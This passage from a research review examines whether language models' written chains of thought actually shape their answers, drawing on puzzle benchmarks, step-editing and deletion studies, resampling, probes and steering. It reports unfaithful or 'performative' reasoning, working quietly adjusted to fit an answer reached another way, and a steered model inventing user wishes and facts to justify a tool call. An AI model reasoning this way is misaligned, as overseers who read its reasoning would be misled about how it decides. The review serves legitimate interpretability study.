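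Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat Shojaee and colleagues used, so they had marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that long answers run into output limits, since a 13-disk solution needs some 82,000 tokens at about 10 tokens per move. In a small number of trials, several models did very well on 15 disks when they could write a short program to print the moves.

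The output limit cannot explain the whole collapse. As Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed before nine disks, and a nine-disk solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early to avoid very long answers, and quotes one model's output to that effect.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, offer a simpler explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes m moves without an error with probability pᵐ. Even a model that is right 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of finishing 13 disks. A model that is right 99.5% of the time would do as follows:

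| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse because each extra disk adds so many moves. This does not explain why Claude failed within the first few moves of a river puzzle whose solution takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles were rare in its training data. Without code, o4-mini declared some solvable versions of the river puzzle impossible. When Khan and colleagues let it write and run code, it solved a version with 20 pairs.

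The falling effort matters more for deliberation than the errors do, because copying out a thousand moves of a known algorithm is closer to long division than to weighing options. Writing less as a puzzle gets harder seems to fail the fourth condition, but it could also be sensible. More thinking is worthwhile only if it makes success more likely, so a model with almost no chance of completing a puzzle loses little by stopping early. The experiment does not distinguish a sensible decision to stop from a learned tendency to stop at a usual length.

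### Newer models on the same kind of puzzle

All of these models are now old. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls the Apple results wrong and blames a quirk in how developers trained the models of the time. "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", he says, without citing a test. In the same article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that newer models have a higher limit, though the improvement is uneven, and that most of the time they have probably not learned the underlying algorithm.

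Tests from April 2026, which did not include GPT-5.5, fit the view that the limit has moved. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty and accepted only complete, valid solutions. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others began to fail at the third. None solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs.

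There is also evidence that reasoning effort no longer falls as problems get harder, as it once did. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan in a block-stacking task. The even newer models in Ding and colleagues' study differ in how well they match effort to difficulty. The researchers ranked the visual puzzles by how often ten models failed them, then compared how much each model wrote on the hardest and easiest quarters. GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 1.8 times as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max wrote nearly the same amount on both.

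Models that made a larger distinction also tended to solve more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.82. The total amount of reasoning was negatively correlated with success. GPT-6 Astra solved the most puzzles, 74.1%, with only 319 reasoning tokens per attempt. These correlations cover only ten models and can't show that allocating reasoning well causes success. Hard puzzles may also need more moves, and so more text, even if a model doesn't reason more about each move.

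Within a single model, extra effort often helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% at its lowest effort setting to 74.4% at its highest, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 67.2% to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at about 30% at every setting, so its extra reasoning was not worth using on these puzzles.

### Knowing when to stop

A model that deliberates well should also stop when more thinking would add little. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B how many tokens it could use, varying the limit from 512 to 16,384. On graduate-level science questions, the typical length of its reasoning changed only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. The model wrote somewhat less when the prompt mentioned a limit, but the size of the limit made little difference.

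A general instruction to be concise and reach a usable answer early worked better. When the researchers stopped the model at 512 tokens, this instruction raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%, partly because the model had finished more often by then. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have trained effort settings, showed a similar trade-off: they gave better answers by an early deadline at low and medium effort, but could reach higher accuracy at high effort if they had time to finish.

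Long reasoning can also preserve a mistake. Ding and colleagues examined 293 failed attempts by three open models. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to label the reasoning and checked a sample by hand. In 68% of the attempts, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it in 89% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts the reasoning reached most or all of the correct solution, and in 36 of those the model went back to its first idea. One model worked out where a falling block would land, stated the result, and then submitted the cell it had picked at the start.

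The models also reported details that were not on the screen, in 58% of the shortest quarter of these attempts and 85% of the longest quarter. The researchers looked only at failures, so these figures leave out cases where a model corrected itself and solved the puzzle. They still show that a model can write out many doubts and alternatives with little effect on what it does.

Something similar may happen with nonsense questions. The Decoder reports results from Peter Gostev of the testing company Arena.ai, in which GPT-5.5 clearly rejected about 45% of such questions, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more reasoning, rejected about 35%. Gostev's explanation is that reasoning models often use the extra time to rationalise the nonsense.

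### Choosing whether to reason

In some products, the overall system, rather than the model that answers, decides whether to reason. Wei et al. describe how GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. A system like this could meet the fourth condition even if neither model would on its own.

A model that decides for itself whether to write out its reasoning has to learn which questions call for it, and training can teach it the wrong cues. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied a different choice, between solving school mathematics problems in words and solving them in computer code. Half of the training solutions used words and half used code. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the model became increasingly confident about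 which kind a new problem required, although the training examples provided no basis for the choice. When each problem came with both kinds, the model's preferences stayed balanced.

As training went on, the confident model's first attempts improved, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right rose and then fell sharply, because the model had stopped trying the alternative. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the choice between reasoning and answering directly. If the same thing happens with that choice, a model could start to deliberate out of habit, because a question resembles those that came with long solutions in training.

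### What the comparison cannot show

A higher score with reasoning on shows that writing helped, but not that the model chose its answer because of what it wrote. The experiments with dots showed that extra tokens can help even if they carry no meaning, and the model may have settled on its answer before writing the steps. Forcing a reasoning model to answer at once also puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which Ward and colleagues note could lower its score and make the benefit of writing look larger than it is.

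A small difference in score is also hard to interpret, because gains and losses can cancel out. On the deepest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B got 49 right only with reasoning and 39 right only without it. Reasoning changed the result on 88 questions but raised the number of correct answers by only 10.

To control for text length, Carlon and colleagues replaced a model's unfinished reasoning with equally long reasoning about a different question, then asked for an answer. Accuracy fell by about 18 points in both Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, so the models were using something specific to the question. Random tokens reduced accuracy less, which suggests that misleading content does some of the harm. But unfinished reasoning sometimes already states an answer, and a model can improve its accuracy by copying that answer without following the argument for it.

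## Experiments that alter the written steps

The third condition for deliberative control is that weighing options affects the choice. Researchers can test part of this from outside the model by altering or deleting part of its chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the written steps affected the answer. When the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it some other way, repeated the same information elsewhere, or corrected the change.

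### The first tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several of the methods that researchers still use. They tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, where its chains averaged four sentences. They altered the chains in four ways:

- They cut the chain short and asked for an answer.
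- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.

In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population has at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model continued with the wrong number, reached 6%, and picked the wrong option.

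On average across the places where they could appear, such mistakes changed about half of the answers to algebra problems but only 7% of the answers to easy science questions. The model could answer 96% of those science questions without any reasoning. Dots did not improve accuracy. Rewording made little difference to accuracy, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words.

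A model can also depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On a set of logic questions, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but inserting mistakes into those steps changed about 31% of the answers. Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning would not have revealed this dependence.

Larger models seemed to depend on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reasoning changed fewer answers when the problems were easier or the model was larger. This suggests that how much a model depends on its reasoning is determined by how hard the problem is for that model.

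### Following a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the role of difficulty more closely. In their worked example, someone has 5 apples and buys more. The model's reasoning includes the step "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The researchers change the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12, delete everything after that step, and make the model continue. They sort the result into one of three categories:

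- **Bypass.** The model writes that she has 8 apples, as if the error were not there.
- **Self-correction.** The model points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and then gets the right answer.
- **Error propagation.** The model concludes that she has 12 apples.

Deleting the later text matters because that text would still contain the correct total. Jia and Mu also avoided asking the question again in a new message, which could have prompted the model to start over. They used only questions that the model had already answered correctly in at least three steps, and altered a step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning.

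The test covered three small models on school mathematics problems, the MMLU exam and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The accuracy column is for Gemma, and the other columns show how often each model propagated the error.

| Task set | Gemma-2-9B accuracy | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
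| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed wrong steps about ten times as often on the hardest set as on the easiest. But the researchers had changed numbers and operators in the school problems and inserted false statements in the other two sets, so the kind of edit could have caused the difference. They therefore tried both kinds of edit on Gemma's solutions to the school problems and to a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard.

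| Edit | School mathematics | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Gemma propagated more errors on the harder task with either kind of edit. A statistical analysis of all the results attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of edit. But the kind of edit made a large difference in the last column, where changed numbers did far more damage than false statements, presumably because they corrupted the calculation. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. Adding one to a number had nearly the same effect as doubling it and adding three.

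Human checks found the same trend, but it was less steep. In a random sample of the original results, the rate of error propagation on BIG-Bench Hard was 44% according to the automatic labels and 24% according to two human annotators. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. The annotators found a rate of 15% on MMLU and no error propagation on school mathematics. The division between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell the two apart, and rewording its instructions changed the share of bypasses among the remaining cases from 4% to 89%.

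These results fit the theory that a model needs written steps only for calculations it cannot complete within its layers. A wrong total in the text does little harm to Gemma's answer when it can work out the number of apples directly from the question, but otherwise it has to rely on the text, including any errors.

The DeepSeek model, a distilled reasoning model, propagated few errors on any task set. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training taught it to check its work. But they altered the solution that this model writes after its thinking section, so if the thinking section was still in the input, the model could instead have used the correct reasoning there.

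### Deleting one step at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models. After each deletion, they gave the model the question again with the remaining sentences. On 486 medical exam questions, only 1.7% of deletions changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer.

Other models' answers to the medical questions changed more often, in 4% of deletions for DeepSeek-V3.2, 24% for o4-mini, 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73% for Nemotron-Ultra. But Gemini answered only 42% of the questions correctly and Nemotron 26%. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it after almost any edit, so the high rates for Gemini and Nemotron are weak evidence of careful reasoning.

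The rate was also low in a second medical study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), in which researchers blanked out the steps of three commercial models one by one. According to the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removing steps improved answers about as often as it harmed them. The review adds that the method's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one whose content is repeated elsewhere.

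A chain of thought might note that a patient's hearing loss began after chemotherapy, and later that the chemotherapy drug is known to damage hearing. If either sentence alone is enough to identify the drug, deleting one won't change the answer, even if deleting both would.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy cannot explain the lowest rates, but their argument doesn't work. They reason that if a chain contained k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step would disrupt at most 1/k of them. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, only 0.1% of deletions changed its answer, and they take this to imply at least 1,000 routes. But two independent routes are enough for a rate of zero, because deleting any one step leaves at least one route intact and the answer stays the same. The question itself also provides a route whenever the model can answer without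 reasoning.

They also conclude that reinforcement learning produces models whose answers depend on their written steps. Much of the evidence comes from o4-mini, which changed its answer after 88% of deletions on both film reviews and school mathematics. In another test, they gave the model a film review with one sentence of its earlier reasoning. It matched its earlier answer only 1.6% of the time, although random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match about half the time. Many of the "changed" answers were therefore probably blank or unreadable, so the 88% figure is weak evidence of how o4-mini reasons.

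Another of their experiments involves something closer to weighing options. They wrote some reviews with one clear signal and others with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. In three general-purpose models, deletions changed 3% to 18% of the answers for the clear reviews and 28% to 35% for the conflicting ones. The individual steps seem to matter more when there are conflicting signals to weigh. However, a mixed review has no obviously correct label, so smaller changes to the text might also change the answer.

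Altering a step may have no effect if other sentences repeat its content. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measured the effect of slightly changing the numbers in a step, both with the rest of the chain intact and with wrong numbers in the rest of the chain. The second measurement can reveal a large effect that repetition hides in the first.

### Finding the influential sentences

A deleted or corrupted sentence leaves a text that the model would probably not have written. Resampling avoids this problem by having the model write its own alternatives. The researcher keeps the chain up to a certain sentence and has the model continue from there many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares the final answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow a replacement with a different meaning:

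importance = Σ p(answer without) × ln [p(answer without) / p(answer with)]

The sum covers all possible answers. "With" means that the chain contains the original sentence, and "without" means that it contains a replacement.

Suppose a shopping agent's reasoning includes a sentence recalling that noodles made the user ill. With that sentence, the agent buys rice 80% of the time and noodles 20%. When other sentences replace it, the agent buys each half the time. The sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.22. A sentence that made no difference would score 0.

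*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied resampling to two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than sentences that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. One likely reason is that a calculation usually has one correct result, which the model can reach again in a new continuation, while a different plan can lead to a different answer. Deliberation should also have its largest effect where the model could continue in several ways.

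Even resampling can underestimate a sentence's effect, because reasoning models often bring back an idea after researchers remove it. If they remove an agent's sentence about the illness, for example, the agent may mention the illness again three sentences later. *Thought Branches* therefore also measured the effect of keeping an idea out of the entire chain, and counted how many interventions this took. An idea that keeps coming back must have a source other than the removed sentence, such as the user's request.

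### Recovering from an error

An experiment that alters a written step and compares only final answers cannot distinguish a model that corrects the error from one that never used the step. The first model is still using its written reasoning, just as a person who corrects a wrong number while adding up a bill is still using their arithmetic.

Reasoning models are good at recovering from disruptions to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the reasoning of nine open models at five points and inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters, paragraphs from Wikipedia, or the beginning of reasoning about an unrelated topic. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems, though the smallest model did worst and early disruptions did more harm. The researchers used only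 problems that every model had already solved, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that errors do the least damage on such problems.

The models often responded to a disruption by expressing doubt. After a paragraph about the American Civil War appeared in the middle of a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem. About 15% of the sentences in a chain normally expressed doubt, but the share rose sharply after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. A correct step written by another model could also trigger a "Wait", so the models sometimes reacted to unfamiliar text as well as to errors.

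These expressions of doubt seem to help the models solve problems. When von Recum and colleagues reworded the reasoning without changing its content, they removed much of the doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, often wrote less, and solved somewhat fewer problems. Rewording had made little difference in the older model that Lanham and colleagues tested. Adding the word "Wait" after a disruption usually helped by a few points at most, but it helped much more when the disruption had led the model onto an unrelated topic. When such a disruption came early, adding "Wait" raised the success rate on logic problems by about 20 points.

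Recovery could also lengthen the reasoning. An inserted Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of the reasoning at least 50% longer in every model, and more than seven times as long in two.

Success sometimes depended more on which model continued the chain than on the earlier text. When the strong model QwQ-32B took over from a much weaker model 30% of the way through a disrupted chain, it succeeded on 97% of problems, compared with 99% when it continued its own reasoning. The weaker model succeeded on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's chain and 65% when it continued its own.

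A model can recover from an inserted error without acknowledging it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) put errors into gpt-oss-20b's working on three-digit additions and labelled 60 of its continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3%. In the rest, it reached the correct answer without acknowledging the error. In one case, the model was adding 175 in parts, and the altered text had it add 500 instead of 100 first. It then subtracted 325, as if this had been the plan, and got the right total. It seems to have adjusted the working to fit an answer it could get another way.

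Most of the errors in these experiments contradict the question, so a model can detect them. Altering a judgement, such as "this user cares more about price than quality", would test the third condition more directly. Such a judgement can decide which option is better, and the altered version may not contradict anything in the prompt, in which case the model could not correct it by rereading the question.

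### Training on the wrong steps

Researchers can also alter the steps before a model learns from them. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze. One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a record of how a standard search algorithm had found it. A second learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the search records shuffled so that each maze came with the record for a different maze. A third learned from the mazes and paths alone.

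| Training data | New mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Correct search records | 79.9% |
| Search records from other mazes | 83.3% |
| No search records | 10.0% |

The irrelevant records helped as much as the correct ones. The second model wrote a search record before giving each path, and although the record was never valid for the maze it was solving, the path was usually correct. After further training by reinforcement learning, it solved 99.5% of the mazes, while the model with correct records solved 89.6%.

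When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled a small share of the records, accuracy fell, but it rose again as they shuffled most of them. They suggest that the benefit comes from using a consistent kind of text, whether or not it is correct. The results were largely similar when they trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, in the same ways.

As with filler dots, the network may have used the extra positions for hidden calculations, or the irrelevant records may have carried useful information in a form that people can't read. In either case, a record of searching one maze does not compare the paths through another. A model can therefore need its written steps to succeed even when their content doesn't compare its options.

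Models can also learn to depend on correct steps. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), researchers trained a small transformer on two million short calculations. Each contained an expression with two operations, an intermediate step and a result, such as 2 × 5 + 3, then 10 + 3, then 13. When every training example was correct, the model's result depended strongly on the intermediate step, although the model could have learned to calculate directly from the original expression. When enough of the intermediate steps contained random errors, the model learned to rely on the original expression instead.

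### Copying the last line

Corrupting a step may also change the answer only because the model copies the answer from that step. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems, for example, often end with a line such as "The answer is 24".

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) took solutions from a standard collection and corrupted the last third of each. This lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the line that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the original effect therefore came from that line, although the first result alone would have suggested that the last steps of the calculation mattered most.

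Garcia also gave models correct working that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion weights followed the wrong last line 63% to 100% of the time. The rate was 30% for a model with 14 billion weights and about 1% for one with 32 billion, so the problem may be small in the largest current models. In ordinary use, a model that copies the last line may still need the earlier steps to write that line.

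The same problem could affect other experiments in different ways. Basu and Chakraborty's example of a medical chain ends by stating the answer, so the model could copy that answer even after they remove an earlier step. This would make the steps look less important than they are. Jia and Mu removed the text after the altered step, but some of their false statements named a wrong option as the answer. On MMLU, Gemma followed 31% of these confident assertions, compared with 8.5% of edits that only contradicted a fact. In some of the cases they counted as following a wrong step, the model may therefore have copied a wrong answer.

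### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a model may process an altered step differently from the original. To add 111 and 435, gpt-oss-20b typically adds 400, then 30, then 5. The researchers changed 511 to 611 in the middle step, 511 + 30 = 541. If the model relied on the written number, it should have continued with 641, but it used the altered number only 21% of the time at this step. This suggests that it mostly got the sum from somewhere else.

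The researchers then recorded how the model attended to earlier tokens during additions without errors, and forced it to use that attention pattern while processing the altered text. The model now used the altered number 73% of the time. As a control, they imposed patterns recorded from other runs with errors, and the model used the altered number only 15% of the time, so imposing a pattern was not enough to produce the effect. The model apparently relies on the written number when nothing is wrong, but shifts its attention away when the number doesn't fit.

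In this case, altering the text made a step look much less important than it normally is. But the 73% figure may be too high, because forcing a network to use a recorded pattern also puts it in an artificial state. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such interventions activated pathways that a network does not ordinarily use. They also tested mainly one model on one easy task.

Text edits can also overstate how much a model relies on its written steps. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) instead changed a step's representation inside the network and checked whether the answer changed to the specific one predicted. By this measure, 77% of Qwen3-4B's steps affected the answer, compared with 88% when the text of the same problems was edited. The gap was largest on the easiest problems. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 68% on problems with two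 steps to 30% on problems with six. Longer problems therefore do not always make a model rely more on its written steps, and a small model may lose track of its steps on the problems where it most needs them.

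## When the answer is settled inside the model

Researchers can also leave a chain of thought unaltered and track how the answer forms as the model writes. If the model already favours an option before the first sentence of reasoning, the written reasoning did not create that preference, though it may still overturn it. If the favoured option changes during the reasoning, the reasoning is probably contributing to the choice.

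### Three instruments

The simplest method is to force an early answer. Researchers stop the chain partway, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record how the model completes it. Doing this after every sentence shows what the model would have answered at each point. The results need little interpretation because they are the model's own answers, but the added phrase pushes the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept reasoning.

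A probe needs no interruption. It is a small classifier that learns to predict the model's eventual answer from the network's activations. For a choice between two options, a common form is:

probability of option A = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here x is the list of activations at one position in the text, and w is an equally long list of learned weights. The term w·x is the sum of each activation times its weight. Researchers train the probe on some questions and test it on others. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about the coming answer, but the network may not use that information.

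Steering tests whether it does. Here the direction that researchers add is the difference between the average activations when the model chose A and when it chose B:

new activations = old activations + α × (average for A − average for B)

A positive α pushes the model towards A and a negative one towards B. If the model switches its answer more often than it does after an equally strong push in an unrelated direction, the tested direction influences the choice. This comparison is needed because any strong push can disrupt the network, and a disrupted model that guesses between two options will switch about half the time.

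### Recall questions and hard science

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied probes and forced answers to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They compared the results with what another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could infer from the text alone. Gemini received the chain up to some point and had to name the answer the original model had settled on, or reply "N/A" if the text did not yet show one.

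The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam that mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the chain, while the reader could not identify it until later. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

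The researchers quantified this by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the chain. A difference near 0 means the two improved at about the same rate.

| Model | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

These are differences in slope, so 0.417 does not mean that the probe was 41.7 points more accurate. A steady gap between the two curves would give a value of 0, and the probes did stay somewhat ahead of the reader on the science questions. The reader also had to wait for signs of a conclusion, so it will be late on any chain that gives its reasons first, as it would be with a well-organised essay.

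Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". A probe assigned more than 90% confidence to one option as soon as the question ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

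Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that is correct in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after R1 discussed each option. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

If much of the text has no effect on the answer, a system could stop early. The researchers simulated this by ending R1's reasoning once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. On the recall questions, a 95% threshold kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On the science questions, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. R1 therefore did poorly on the recall questions by the fourth condition, which is to deliberate when the benefit justifies the extra computation.

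The researchers also checked whether phrases of doubt and discovery are part of the performance. They had Gemini mark every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. The marked steps made up 2.0% of the text in these responses and 4.5% in the others. The abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where confidence shifts is stronger than this roughly twofold difference supports.

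The order of events was even less clear. On recall questions, reconsiderations tended to come after a shift in the probe's prediction in R1, but before one in gpt-oss-120b. Changing the window size or the definition of a shift altered these patterns considerably.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find the sentence after which a model's answer is stable. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence i, they recorded pᵢ, the model's confidence in whichever answer it then preferred. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

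i* = the value of i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning, then 0.24, 0.30, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 after each of five sentences. The increases are 0.04, 0.06, 0.55, 0.03 and 0.02, so the third sentence is the boundary because it has the largest increase.

Every chain has a boundary where the model's confidence increases most, so the evidence for a sudden commitment is the size of that increase, not the boundary's existence. In 3,119 chains by gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary also came well before the end, after 13% to 23% of the text in Gemma, depending on the task, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Later sentences often contained hedging and rechecking, but the model's confidence stayed high.

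Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard competition problems, by up to 5 in either direction, and forced the model to answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer survived, changes before the boundary | Answer survived, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion. When they changed numbers after the boundary, the model still had all the correct working before it, but when they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed all the later text, where the model might have recovered.

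A more basic problem is that the boundary is drawn in hindsight. A recheck that overturns an answer tends to count as reasoning before the boundary, because the new answer usually brings its own rise in confidence, but a recheck that confirms the answer counts as reasoning after it and appears to have done nothing. Yet adding up a bill a second time is useful even if the total is the same, because it could have come out differently. The researchers warn against concluding that the later text is useless. It might, for example, help with follow-up questions.

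Before the boundary, many chains contained at least one confident answer that the model later abandoned. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b gave these guesses an average probability of 0.69. Chains that contained them averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same guesses at similar points.

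Abandoned guesses are good evidence that reasoning can change an answer, because the model would have answered differently if it had stopped there. They are weaker evidence that the model was weighing rival hypotheses. A model multiplying 17 by 24 that has just written the partial result "68" may answer 68 if forced to, because that is the latest number in the text. Different attempts would pass through the same partial results at similar points, so this could also explain why the guesses recur.

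### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues concluded that early commitment depends on how hard the question is. They also tested smaller models distilled from R1 and found that the largest model's answers to recall questions were readable earliest, presumably because it knew more of them outright. Scalena and colleagues concluded that the model family matters more than the task.

Part of this disagreement comes from which questions each group kept. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This suited their purpose, because a boundary means little if the model starts out confident. But it also removed the easy recall questions on which R1's reasoning had looked most performative. The resulting narrower range of difficulty makes differences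 between models stand out more.

The two groups also measured different things. One compared the information in the network with the information in the text, and the other measured how far through the chain the model's confidence jumped. By the second measure, a model that habitually adds long checks will have an early jump even if it needed every sentence before it.

Each group's results partly support the other's view. On hard science questions, the slope difference was 0.012 for R1 and 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b, so it depended heavily on the model. Within gpt-oss-20b, the boundary ranged from 43% to 68% of the text, depending on the task. Task difficulty probably determines how much reasoning a model needs, and training determines how much it writes after that.

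### Predicting a choice before the reasoning starts

Most of these questions have a correct answer that a model can recall or calculate. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the decision whether to use a software tool, which is closer to choosing an action. Each prompt contained a user's request and usually descriptions of some tools. The model could call a tool or respond in another way, such as answering directly or asking for missing information.

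The researchers trained probes on the activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first token of reasoning. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random case in which the model later used a tool above a random case in which it did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. Their scores dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end.

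Next, they steered the models towards or away from using a tool. The strongest steering switched between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the test set and whether the steering was towards or away from tool use. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task switched none.

In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play music. When steered towards using a tool, it still wrote in its reasoning that the tool did not match the request, but added that the user might want the song played through the available function, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on one test set, they gave the same classification to 58 of the switches towards using a tool. In 53 of these, the steered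 reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar experiments on five models that had no special reasoning training. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from its premises, a social interaction is acceptable, or a sentence about sports is plausible. The table gives accuracy without and with written reasoning for the two largest models, and the score of a probe applied just before the reasoning began.

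| Task | Gemma 2 9B accuracy | Probe | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87% → 88% | 0.999 | 75% → 87% | 1.000 |
| Logic | 65% → 90% | 0.878 | 78% → 89% | 0.778 |
| Social | 90% → 89% | 0.996 | 87% → 86% | 0.998 |
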